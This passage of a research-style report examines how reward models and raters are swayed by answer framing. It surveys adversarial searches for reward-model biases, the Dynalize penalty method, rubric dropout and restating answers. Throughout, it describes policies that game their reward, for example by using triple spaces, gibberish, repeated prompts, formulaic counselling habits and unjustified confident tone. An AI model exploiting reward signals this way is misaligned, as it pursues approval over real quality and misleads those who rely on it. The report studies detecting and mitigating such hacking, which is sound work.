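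Failures can also be rare overall and still affect many questions. In the picture experiment, among questions that had passed every change applied on its own, fewer than 0.6% of the combined changes caused an error, but more than a quarter of the questions had at least one combination that failed. Even at a failure rate of 0.6%, 300 random draws would all pass about one time in six.

### Why no list of dimensions is complete

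Sampling more versions of an answer doesn't help with a dimension that the versions never vary. No list of dimensions can be complete, because the dimensions come from how people describe answers, and there is no limit to the ways of describing one. Confidence could be a single dimension, or it could be split into tone, hedging words and a stated probability. Other candidates include whether the answer opens with a question, which treatment it names last and how closely it resembles a hospital leaflet.

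Published lists of biases in model judges vary in length and content. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an early study that described three biases and a later one that tested six, including the effects of majority opinion and distracting text. Some lists also include failures unrelated to framing, such as overlooking a logical error because the final result is right.

The way framings are described also determines what counts as a combination. Suppose an answer can put either treatment first and either treatment in bold, and raters approve more when the same treatment has both. If the dimensions are "which comes first" and "which is in bold", the effect depends on both together, so averaging over each dimension separately won't show it. If the dimensions are "which comes first" and "whether the bold treatment comes first", the second alone accounts for the whole effect.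 In the picture experiment, 25 versions could cover every pair when type and strength were separate factors. If the researchers had treated each degraded picture as one setting and each garbled question as another, covering every pair would have required all 400 combinations. Two developers could therefore both claim to have covered every pair after running very different tests.

The wording of a rewrite instruction matters too. Reber and colleagues compare an instruction to make an answer "more helpful" with one that adds a request for further relevant information or clarification. The second tests a more specific attribute, although both tests might be labelled "helpfulness". The number of framing features isn't fixed, so developers can't derive a target number of environments from the theorem that environments must outnumber spurious features.

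### Framings that carry information

It would also be a mistake to vary everything and require approval to stay the same, because some features of an answer that look like framing carry information. Kearns and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

The two statements about the swab test are an example. Someone who takes the test will know early, but a person who skips it might find out from a blood test. The negative statement suggests that the swab is the only way to know, and people rated it 2.20 points lower when the scenario mentioned other tests, while their ratings of the positive statement hardly changed. The raters were responding sensibly to two different claims. Collins and colleagues cite Sher and McKenzie (2006) among the sources for a stricter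 definition of a framing effect, which requires the two versions to be logically equivalent and to convey the same information.

Logically equivalent framings can still give a listener different information, because a speaker's choice of words can be evidence. A doctor might say that 90% of patients survive an operation when that rate is better than usual, and that 10% die when it is worse. A patient who knows this habit can infer from the wording how the rate compares with the usual one. If a screen discards approval that differs between the two versions, it may discard a reasonable inference.

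Stated confidence raises the same problem. Suppose an assistant's confident answers are right 90% of the time and its tentative ones 60%. A rater who can't check the facts and has one answer of each kind will pick a right answer 90% of the time by trusting the tone, and 75% of the time by ignoring it. But if training rewards a confident tone whether or not it is justified, the assistant will learn to sound confident about everything, and its tone will stop being informative. Requiring that approval not depend on confidence removes that incentive, but it also removes any reward for expressing doubt when the assistant is unsure. Confidence should match accuracy, and developers need questions with known answers to test whether it does.

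### Rewrites that change the content

A screen can also penalise approval for responding to a real difference that the rewriter introduced. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a film reviewer had expected the acting instructors to "apologize for how poor the acting was". GPT-4o was told to change only the sentiment, and it wrote a review admiring the "unique performances". A rater who judged the two reviews differently would be responding to their different claims about the film.

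Their double rewrite assumes that side effects don't interact with the feature under test, so it is an awkward fit for tests of combinations, which are meant to find interactions. Adding a feature to answers that lack it can also have a substantially different effect from removing it from answers that have it. As a policy uses a framing more often, the effect of removing it becomes more relevant, and a test that only adds the framing won't measure that effect.

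Changing several dimensions of the framing at once increases the risk of also altering the content. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of doing so. In a covering array for ten dimensions with three settings each, versions typically change six or seven dimensions. If the errors are independent, nearly 30% of those versions would alter the content.

Wan and Wang limited this problem by using mechanical edits that didn't change digits, negations or question words. Developers could use similar rules to swap the order of two treatments or turn bullet points into paragraphs, although swapping the order can break a sentence that refers back to the first treatment. A rule can't easily make an answer more flattering or more confident without changing what the answer implies.

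### Preferences formed while answering

The argument so far assumes that raters have a stable opinion of an answer, which framing distorts and a screen could recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute that assumption for questions about values. They draw on decades of research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold or formed preferences on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. For example, people may prefer option A in a direct choice but rate option B higher on a scale. People making such judgements may have no underlying opinion that is free of framing.

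Averaging over framings doesn't solve this. Suppose a rater gives an answer 7 out of 10 when treatment A comes first and 5 when B comes first. The average is 6 if the test uses both orders equally, but 6.5 if three-quarters of the versions put A first. When the rater has no settled opinion, the designers' choice of versions helps determine the "corrected" approval. An equal mix may be a reasonable convention, but it doesn't recover a preference the rater already held.

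Discarding unstable judgements also changes the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from collections of human ratings, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't show which verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend caution with constructed preferences and exclude only judgements that show no sign of a preference. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, unless the variation comes from something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

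Consistency can also mislead when raters are measuring different things. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both pass the screen if each rater's judgements stay steady under every framing.

### How wider tests lead to overcorrection

Each comparison that developers add increases the chance of rejecting sound approval by accident. Suppose random variation alone pushes a comparison outside the tolerance 5% of the time. A screen that varies ten dimensions one at a time makes 20 comparisons. If their errors are independent and the screen discards any approval that fails once, it discards 64% of the approvals that framing doesn't affect. Developers could reduce that figure to 5% by widening the tolerance, but larger framing effects would then get through. If the errors are normally distributed, the tolerance would need to be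 about 1.5 times as wide for 20 comparisons and nearly twice as wide for 300.

Even a narrow correction can make judgements less accurate. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a position-swapping correction lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people from 83.5% to 76% on about 200 difficult comparisons. A policy trained on the corrected verdicts would have learned from a less accurate judge, though the study didn't involve one.

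The Gaussian model shows when removing a feature from approval does more harm than good. Let the features of answers be independent, each with variance 1. Approval gives feature $i$ a weight $w_i$, while the feature's true worth is $v_i$. Training shifts its average by $w_i/\beta$, which adds $v_i w_i/\beta$ to the true value of the answers and $w_i^2/2\beta$ to the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The net gain is

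$$\frac{2 v_i w_i - w_i^2}{2\beta} = \frac{v_i^2 - (w_i - v_i)^2}{2\beta}$$

This is largest when approval gives the feature exactly its true worth. If approval gives it a weight of 1 and a screen reduces that weight to zero, the screen helps only when the true worth is below one half. At $\beta = 0.5$, the benefit of screening the feature is $1 - 2v_i$.

Suppose ten features each have a weight of 1 in approval, but their true worth rises from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The first might be a compliment, and later ones might be features such as stated confidence, which are partly framing and partly information. The developers begin with the features that are most clearly framing.

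| Features screened | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 |

Screening all ten features is no better than screening only the first. The developers could avoid the loss by reducing each weight to the feature's true worth instead of to zero, but they would need to know how much each feature is worth.

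## Can adversarial search find the framings a test missed?

Developers can also search for rewrites that change approval a lot and then work out what those rewrites have in common, rather than choosing a framing dimension first and testing whether it affects approval. For the patient with two treatments, a program might try thousands of versions of one answer and find that nearly all the best-rated versions put treatment A first. Developers would then add order to their list of framings to test. Researchers have built several searches of this kind since 2025. They all use reward models, which can score thousands of answers cheaply, so they don't directly test which framings sway people.

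### The search problem

Write $a(x,y)$ for the approval of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $c(y)$ for the reasons the answer gives, and $f_i(y)$ for its level on tested dimension $i$. The search looks for the rewrite $y'$ that solves

$$\max_{y'} \; a(x,y') - a(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(y') = c(y) \;\text{ and }\; f_i(y') = f_i(y) \text{ for every tested } i$$

If the gain exceeds the screen's tolerance, the rewrite has exposed a framing that the screen missed.

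The gain is easy to measure when a reward model supplies the approval. Developers who can vary a tested dimension, such as length or flattery, can usually measure it too. But there is no direct measure of $c$, so in practice a language model reads both versions and judges whether they say the same thing.

Checking that a rewrite keeps the same content takes less expertise than judging its quality. A person with no medical training can see that two answers recommend the same treatment for the same reasons, without knowing whether the reasons are sound. But changing the content is often the easiest way to change approval, so a search tends to collect rewrites that changed the content and wrongly passed the check. Suppose that out of 10,000 rewrites, 1,000 raise approval by changing the content and 20 raise it through framing alone. If the check wrongly passes 5% of the content changes, the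 search returns 50 false discoveries and at most 20 real ones.

An example from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, shows how easily an edit meant to change only an answer's form can also change its content. To test whether a reward model favours answers that begin with a direct reply, they had a language model edit answers to the question "Why can cattle fly?" One original answer was confused, saying that cattle had wings but could not naturally fly. The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. This made the answer more direct, but it also added the first clear and correct statement. In the opposite test, the edit moved another answer's direct reply from the start to after the explanation, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. Two language models judged a sample of edits made in this way and gave them average marks above 9 out of 10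 for changing only what they should.

People and language models can also disagree about which answers are bad. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked both to compare pairs of answers. In each pair, a search had produced an answer that one reward model preferred but that should have been worse. Human judges agreed that it was worse in 83% of cases, but a large Llama model agreed in only 24%. The Llama figure is lower partly because the researchers counted its verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Even so, a developer who relied on that model would have missed most of the failures that people saw.

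### Searching over descriptions

One way to search is to describe features of answers, such as "opens with a compliment", and test each by adding or removing it.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of named attributes, such as length, formatting, confidence, sycophancy and emoji use, so unlike an adversarial search, it doesn't look for unknown framings. For each attribute, it learns an edit to the last layer of the reward model that reduces the attribute's influence on the score. Given a new collection of answers, it ranks the attributes by how strongly scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the highest-ranked edits. The method doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

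Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on one test of bias and from 67.0% to 73.9% on another. Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies on an edited reward model. One wrote answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 under the original reward model, and both became less sycophantic with no real loss of judged quality. These results are good for the listed attributes, but the method chooses only among attributes that someone has already named, so it could never select an unlisted one such as the order of two treatments. Apart from overall quality, the researchers measured the trained policies on verbosity, length and sycophancy, all of which the list covers.

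Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to propose features to test. It reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and lists features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention bias, to avoid steering it towards biases already described in its training data. Other language models then rewrite answers with and without each feature. The search keeps the features that the reward model scores highest and a stronger judge model scores lowest, generates variations on them, and repeats.

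The audit that found a leading reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words used this method. One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points on average, and the next variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. The search then tried extra spaces between words, which raised the score by 0.91, and finally triple spaces. A search that tested only its first ideas would have stopped at spelling mistakes. In a small comparison with the total number of candidates held constant, five rounds of variation found more than three rounds did, and three found more than one, although the researchers ran each version only once.

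They also tested how much the first step misses by planting known preferences in a reward model, such as one for answers that begin with "Sure". The language model often proposed the right feature even when random noise nearly hid its effect on the score. It did much worse when almost none or almost all of the sampled answers had the feature. If every sampled answer lists treatment A first, for example, the sample gives no evidence that order matters.

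He and colleagues take pairs of answers that a reward model has already ranked and train a language model to name specific behaviours that explain the ranking. To test an explanation, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. Training the language model on these results helped, but still only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests, depending on the models.

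The researchers used 50 pairs ranked by one reward model to identify six candidate biases, including padding, polished language, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Some of these are hard to separate from content. For example, their illustration of precise uncertainty adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a prediction, which is a new claim. Training the reward model to resist all six biases raised its accuracy on a reward-hacking test from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so the discovered biases account for less than a third of the gain.

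### Searching over whole answers

Other methods skip the descriptions and generate answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Someone then has to work out what the answers have in common.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) builds answers one token at a time to find ones the reward model misjudges. At each step, a policy trained on the preference data offers its most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that leads to the lowest score, with an adjustment to keep the text readable. This should produce a good answer that the reward model underrates. To get bad answers that it overrates, the search uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks the tokens that lead to the highest score. The method needs no list of attributes, but it needs policies that reliably produce good or bad answers.

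The search clearly beat random changes and attribute-based rewriting at finding good answers that were underrated. The simpler methods also worked for finding overrated bad answers, the kind a policy in training would exploit. Two language models checked only that each new answer stayed in its class, for example that a harmless answer was still harmless. Two harmless answers can give different advice, so the search finds scoring errors in general, not just those caused by framing.

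Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a second policy to attack the reward model. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the score from another reward model, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that the second case is always worse than the first. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target rates above average and the other model rates very low. The attack worked on three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the failures. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

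The formula can discourage the attacker from using framings that sway people. The researchers set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Suppose that people favour answers with treatment A first, that both reward models have learned this preference, and that putting A first raises both scores by half a point. With $\lambda = 10$, putting A first changes the attacker's reward by $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$, so training teaches the attacker to avoid it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss errors that all the reward models share, and those errors are likely to include favouring framings that sway people.

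| Method | What it searches over | What it needs beforehand | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Edits for listed attributes | The list | Which listed biases matter for each data set |
| Wang and colleagues | Written descriptions, varied over several rounds | Sample answers and a trusted judge model | Triple spaces, invented details |
| He and colleagues | Written explanations of rankings | Ranked pairs and a reliable rewriter | Six candidate biases |
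| Pathmanathan and Huang | Answers, one token at a time | Policies that write reliably good or bad answers | Underrated good answers, overrated bad ones |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Answers from a trained attacker | A second reward model with different errors | Repeated prompts, gibberish, missing punctuation |

Most of these searches look for answers that are worse than their scores suggest. That isn't quite the problem set out above, because putting treatment A first need not make the advice worse. Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias only if the judge model prefers answers without it, which excludes features to which the judge is indifferent. RewardExplainer comes closer, because its two-way test checks only whether the score changes, and a later step removes explanations that concern quality. Wang and colleagues' method could be adapted to search for features that change the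 reward but leave the judge indifferent, provided that the judge doesn't share the bias.

### Searching while the policy trains

The searches so far happen before training or between training runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that searches the policy's own answers as training goes on and penalises the recurring problems it finds.

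They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a counsellor that replies to people seeking mental health support. The reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. Training ran for 200 steps, and at each step the policy wrote 512 replies, 16 for each of 32 conversations. Every five steps, a larger language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 of the latest replies with their scores. Its instructions were to find flaws in the higher-scoring replies that the reward model seemed to reward. It could add at most one penalty each time, and only for a pattern it had seen in replies to at least two different conversations. A second pass rejected duplicates. A smaller language model then checked every new reply against the active penalties, and the training reward became

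$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of active penalties at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise. When no reply in a step showed a pattern, its penalty lapsed.

To measure quality independently of the reward model, the researchers used MindEval, in which the policy counsels simulated patients and a judge model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. Their second experiment used short stories, a different reward model, and a writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

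| | Counselling, best score | Counselling, steps 150–200 | Stories, best score | Stories, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, but most of the improvement lasted when the penalties were added. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and played both the patient and the judge, which could have favoured Dynalize. However, when two other models judged the same conversations, the late-training gaps were 0.46 and 0.64 points.

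About half of the 0.45-point gap in counselling comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and free of formulas. This overlaps with what the penalties target. The gap on clinical accuracy was 0.19. Stopping the unpenalised run at its best point would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45 points, but Dynalize still finished ahead of that point on all five criteria.

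The search produced 20 penalties for counselling, covering habits such as asking several questions at once, offering a menu of two options and opening with casual filler. Over 90% of the unpenalised policy's final replies showed at least one of these habits. The average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. In the story task, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of the unpenalised run, whatever the prompt.

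The penalties were based on reading rather than counterfactual tests. Nobody added a pattern to one reply and removed it from another to confirm that it raised the reward model's score, so some penalties may target patterns that were common for other reasons. Five of the 20 concern unrequested explanations, such as why a breathing exercise works. The policy may have kept finding new versions of a habit that the reward model scored highly, or the duplicate check may have let one penalty through several times. In the second case, a reply could lose half a point several times for one useful explanation, which would be overcorrection.

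Dynalize would also be unlikely to find that treatment A always comes first. The instructions restrict GLM 5.2 to flaws that definitely make a reply worse and exclude neutral style. A judge must also be able to recognise the flaw in a single reply, and putting A first looks reasonable in any one reply.

### Retraining on what the search found

If a search reveals what a reward model gets wrong, developers might need only to fix the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties with replies to the same conversation that triggered at least one, and labelled the penalty-free replies as better. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out preferences (78.61% against 78.48%).

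When they trained a policy on the new reward model without penalties, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They also ran Dynalize with this reward model and report that the patterns it found were mostly different from the first set.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the main worry about counterfactual screens, because the researchers corrected approval for a list of known patterns and then trained a policy on the result. It resembles the rise in stated confidence under a length penalty, but with many patterns instead of one. However, the second list could also differ from the first because GLM 5.2 read different replies, or because the order in which it noticed patterns affected what it reported next. Without a repeat run on the original reward model, it is hard to say how much two lists would differ by chance. Many of the patterns also concern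 what a counsellor chooses to do, such as planning for tomorrow when the patient is talking about today, so they aren't framings in the strict sense. And the approval came from a reward model, so the result doesn't show that psychologists themselves would have been misled by the new patterns.

Bukharin and colleagues had more success with retraining than Baldo and colleagues. They added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model and attacked it again. Policies trained on the final reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before their quality declined. Bukharin and colleagues used answers from a dedicated attacker, while Baldo and colleagues used replies that the policy had produced in ordinary training, which may partly explain the different results. The two studies also used different tasks and reward models.

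Ordinary accuracy tests revealed little about how easily either reward model could be exploited. Bukharin and colleagues' model improved from 83.3% to 84.0% on a standard benchmark and became much harder to exploit. Baldo and colleagues' model improved by 0.13 points, but a policy exploited it again. These tests use answers from an audit distribution, while the failures appear in the answers the policy produces.

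### How hard the search tries

Training is itself a search for answers that score well, so the effort put into an audit should be judged against the effort put into training. In the counselling run, the policy wrote 102,400 replies, and GLM 5.2 read at most 1,280 of them while looking for new patterns. If a pattern appears independently in 1% of replies, a given reading has about a 4% chance of including it in at least two conversations, as the rules require. At 10% of replies, the chance is 84%. The search therefore mostly catches habits that are already spreading, and even then GLM 5.2 has to recognise them as flaws. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covered it. Baldo and colleagues accept that their method cannot prevent an exploit before it shows up in the policy's answers.

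Bukharin and colleagues used far more computing. Ordinary training of a reward model and a policy took 224 GPU-hours, and two rounds of adversarial training brought the total to 672. Each attack used as much computing as the policy training it was meant to protect. In a simulated setting where a large reward model stood in for human values, the attacker produced answers that scored above average but were actually very poor on at least 93% of prompts. A policy given ordinary training for three times the best length did so on at most 3%. With the same amount of computing, an attacker can therefore find far more failures than the policy would, provided they are the kind it is designed to find.

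More searching can also turn up exploits that no policy would reach. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because answers with triple spaces, for example, are far from anything the reference policy writes. Auditors could spend their effort on such oddities and overlook a more natural framing. Other biases are hard to describe, let alone to edit in and out. For example, Fein and colleagues linked scores to the writing styles of particular language models.

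When the approval comes from people, search effort depends on how many judgements developers can afford. Suppose a framing raises ratings by half a point on a ten-point scale, and the difference between two ratings of the same pair has a standard deviation of 2 points. Developers need about 125 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. If they test 256 candidates, roughly the number Wang and colleagues start with, they would get about 13 false alarms at that level. With a threshold strict enough to prevent these, they need about 330 pairs per candidate, or 85,000 in all. If a reward model first narrows the list to ten, they need only about 2,100 pairs in total. But this shortcut misses any framing that sways people if the reward model hasn't learned it. Such misses matter a great deal if the policy trains on human approval, but less if it trains on the reward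 model's scores.

### When to stop searching

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked. This shows that the reward model had become resistant to one kind of attacker, paired with one other reward model. Wang and colleagues found biases in 7 of the 20 topics they tried. They conclude that they probably did not find every bias, though an obvious and widespread one would probably have turned up.

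A search that finds no exploit is more reassuring if it would probably have found one that existed. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a sizeable untested exploit exists. If their search would find such an exploit 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%. Unlike the bound from random sampling, these figures can't be calculated from the number of rewrites tried, so developers have to estimate the search's success rate. One way is to plant known biases, as Wang and colleagues did, but the estimate will probably be too high because people plant the kinds of bias they can think of.

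Two independent searches give another estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one search finds 12 framings, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is $12 \times 10 / 4 = 30$. The searches have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. If 8 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 15, and only about one would remain. The method assumes that every framing is equally easy to find. If some are hard for both searches to find, the estimate will be too low, so it is safer to use it as a reason to keep searching than as a reason to stop. Searches that rely on similar language models will also overlap more than independent ones would, which lowers the estimate further.

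A defensible rule would require the search to start from the same reference policy as the policy being trained, get at least as much optimisation, and face no heavier a penalty for moving away from that reference. It would also require developers to measure how often the search finds planted framings. Even then, the result applies only to the approval that developers searched. Correcting for what they found creates a new training signal, and the retraining experiment suggests that the old results may not carry over to it.

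The search also has to continue for as long as training does. In the story-writing run, Dynalize added a penalty for padding at step 25, dropped it once the pattern disappeared, and had to add it again at step 45. If developers can't keep searching, they can stop training when the search stops.

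## What lowers the risk when the list of framings is incomplete?

Developers who can't list every framing can still make an unlisted one easier to notice or less rewarding for the policy. The evidence for these measures comes from related cases, mostly reward models and model judges, not from policies trained on screened human approval.

### Checking the trained policy's own answers

An exploit shows up in the trained policy's answers, so Lamparth and colleagues advise anyone who corrects a reward to train a policy briefly on the corrected version, or use it to pick the best of several answers, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward. The comparison should cover answer quality and features that the correction didn't target, including at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. The researchers prove that exact measurements of this kind can distinguish a successful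 correction from bias substitution and overcorrection. The comparison needs only the two sets of answers, so it works whether a screen discards approvals or subtracts from them.

They also recommend repeating the check with two reference policies of different lineages. In the Gaussian model, the same screen doubled the exploit with one reference policy and shrank it by a third with another. Developers who tried only the second would think the screen had reduced the exploit.

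If quality falls, trying a weaker correction can help explain why. If quality recovers at half strength, the full correction was probably too strong. If every strength lowers quality, the feature probably carried useful information.

Published work rarely includes the full comparison. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 corrections, of which 12 had evidence of better answers under optimisation and no sign of harm, but lacked the other measurements needed to rule out substitution. None had a measurement of confidence in the optimised policy's answers.

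Developers can preview the effect of training with less compute by sampling answers from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the ideal trained policy. But the preview misses any answer that isn't in the sample. In the earlier example, a policy that had listed treatment A first once in 1,000 answers did so 89% of the time after training with $\beta = 0.1$. A sample of 500 reference answers would contain no such answer about 61% of the time.

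Even a full check covers only the features that developers measure. It can also miss changes that don't affect averages, such as when a policy learns to match its tone to the order of the treatments.

### Framings kept out of the screen

Suppose developers list 12 framing dimensions, screen approval for 8 of them and hold out the other 4, which they measure but never correct. At intervals during training, they neutralise one framing at a time in the policy's latest answers and record how much approval falls. The average fall stays at 0.05 points for the screened dimensions but rises from 0.1 to 0.4 points for the held-out ones.

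The policy is therefore gaining more approval through framings that the screen doesn't cover. If the effects are additive, the 4 held-out framings added 0.4 points of approval to the average answer at the start and 1.6 at the end. If total approval rose by 2 points, 1.2 of those points came from these framings.

A framing's average effect can grow without raters becoming easier to sway, because more answers may use it. If a framing adds 0.5 points to each answer that uses it, its average effect is 0.1 points when a fifth of answers use it and 0.4 when four fifths do. A test on a fixed set of counterfactual pairs would measure 0.5 points both times and miss the change.

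These figures don't show that the screen caused the rise. To find out whether it did, developers need a second policy trained on unscreened approval. If that policy's held-out effect also reaches 0.4, the screen neither helped nor hurt on the held-out dimensions. If it reaches only 0.2, the screen probably pushed the first policy toward them.

Developers should choose the held-out framings at random, because holding out only those that seem minor would probably make the estimate too low. Even a random choice of 4 can miss a problem. If 3 of the 12 framings are exploitable, it misses all three about a quarter of the time. Three training runs, each holding out a different 4, would cover all 12 but require three times as much training.

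A held-out dimension no longer works as an independent test once developers use it for correction. If they add the 4 to the screen, the measured effect may fall to 0.05, but only because they corrected for it, so the figure is no longer evidence about framings outside the screen. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the habits they had discovered, the policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different habits.

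Choosing between screens by their held-out results also uses up those results, though more slowly. Suppose ten screens all have a true held-out effect of 0.4, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The screen with the smallest measured effect will show about 0.25 on average. Developers need to test it on fresh dimensions to find out that it is no better than the rest.

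The held-out dimensions still come from the designers' list. If nobody thought of the order of the treatments, it can't be among the 12. The 0.4 points are therefore a reason to worry about unlisted framings, but the effect of those framings could be different.

### Varying the tests at random

A screen that always tests the same framings leaves the others untested throughout training. Suppose developers can test only 8 of their 12 listed framings at each step. In the Gaussian model with $\beta = 0.5$ and uncorrelated framings, testing the same 8 every time lets each of the other 4 shift by 2 standard deviations. If the developers draw a new 8 at every step, each framing keeps a third of its reward on average, and all 12 shift by 0.67 standard deviations. The total shift is the same, but no listed framing becomes extreme. A framing missing from the list still shifts by 2 standard deviations.

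In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a related method with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. At each training step, their method drops a random part of the list for each prompt. The judge scores all 16 answers to the prompt on the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. Dropping a criterion removes the reward for meeting it, so it corresponds to testing a framing in a screen, not to leaving that framing untested.

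They trained Qwen models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. To estimate quality, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to new questions using rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The table shows the average score this judge gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
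|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout usually helped, but nearly every figure comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the largest model slightly worse on medical questions than dropping none.

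Dropout mostly slowed the decline in quality. On science questions, the largest model peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria dropped, and both runs then lost more than 16 points. Stopping near the peak would have preserved more quality than dropout did, but developers need a trustworthy measure of quality to know when to stop.

New criteria alone would not have revealed the decline. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The training judge graded the same answers on the same new rubrics, and its score kept rising to 72%. Developers who hold out criteria to track quality therefore also need a judge that the policy hasn't trained against.

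Dropout helps, possibly because it makes narrow advantages less reliable. Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being absent, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore steadier for the broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

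Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from one of two pairs of runs, and in the other pair the block version did worse. A screen could test related framings together, such as praise for the question and praise for the person asking it.

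### Restating every answer

Developers could also have an independent model restate each answer in a standard form before anyone judges it. For the patient, the form might list the recommendation, the reasons for and against each treatment, the risks and the degree of confidence, all in the same plain style. This could remove persuasive wording or layout that nobody had thought to test.

Restatement has to remove nearly all of the reward advantage from listing A first. If it removes 90% of the initial 0.9 points, 0.09 points remain. A policy that started out listing A first in 50% of its answers would then do so in 54% at $\beta = 0.5$, but in 71% at $\beta = 0.1$.

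A faithful restatement of a selective answer is just as selective. For example, if the answer leaves out a serious side effect of A, the restatement does too. A heading for serious side effects would reveal that omission, but revealing every omission would require a complete list of headings.

The standard form can also turn a framing exploit into a bias in the advice itself, which is worse. Suppose raters give an extra 0.9 points when the recommended treatment comes first, and the form lists treatments alphabetically. The policy can no longer gain by rearranging the treatments, but it can gain by recommending A, which is always listed first. If the two recommendations are equally good and equally common at the start, training at $\beta = 0.5$ would make the policy recommend A 86% of the time. The form should therefore put the treatments in random order.

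Rewriting experiments give indirect evidence that restating an answer before raters see it could both help and harm. The language model that Reber and colleagues used corrected typing errors without being asked, so restatement may remove differences that nobody listed. But it also changed what a film review claimed, and a restating model could do the same to medical advice. If it clarified a muddled dose, raters would approve an answer whose original wording could confuse a real patient. They also couldn't reward clear writing, because they would never see the original.

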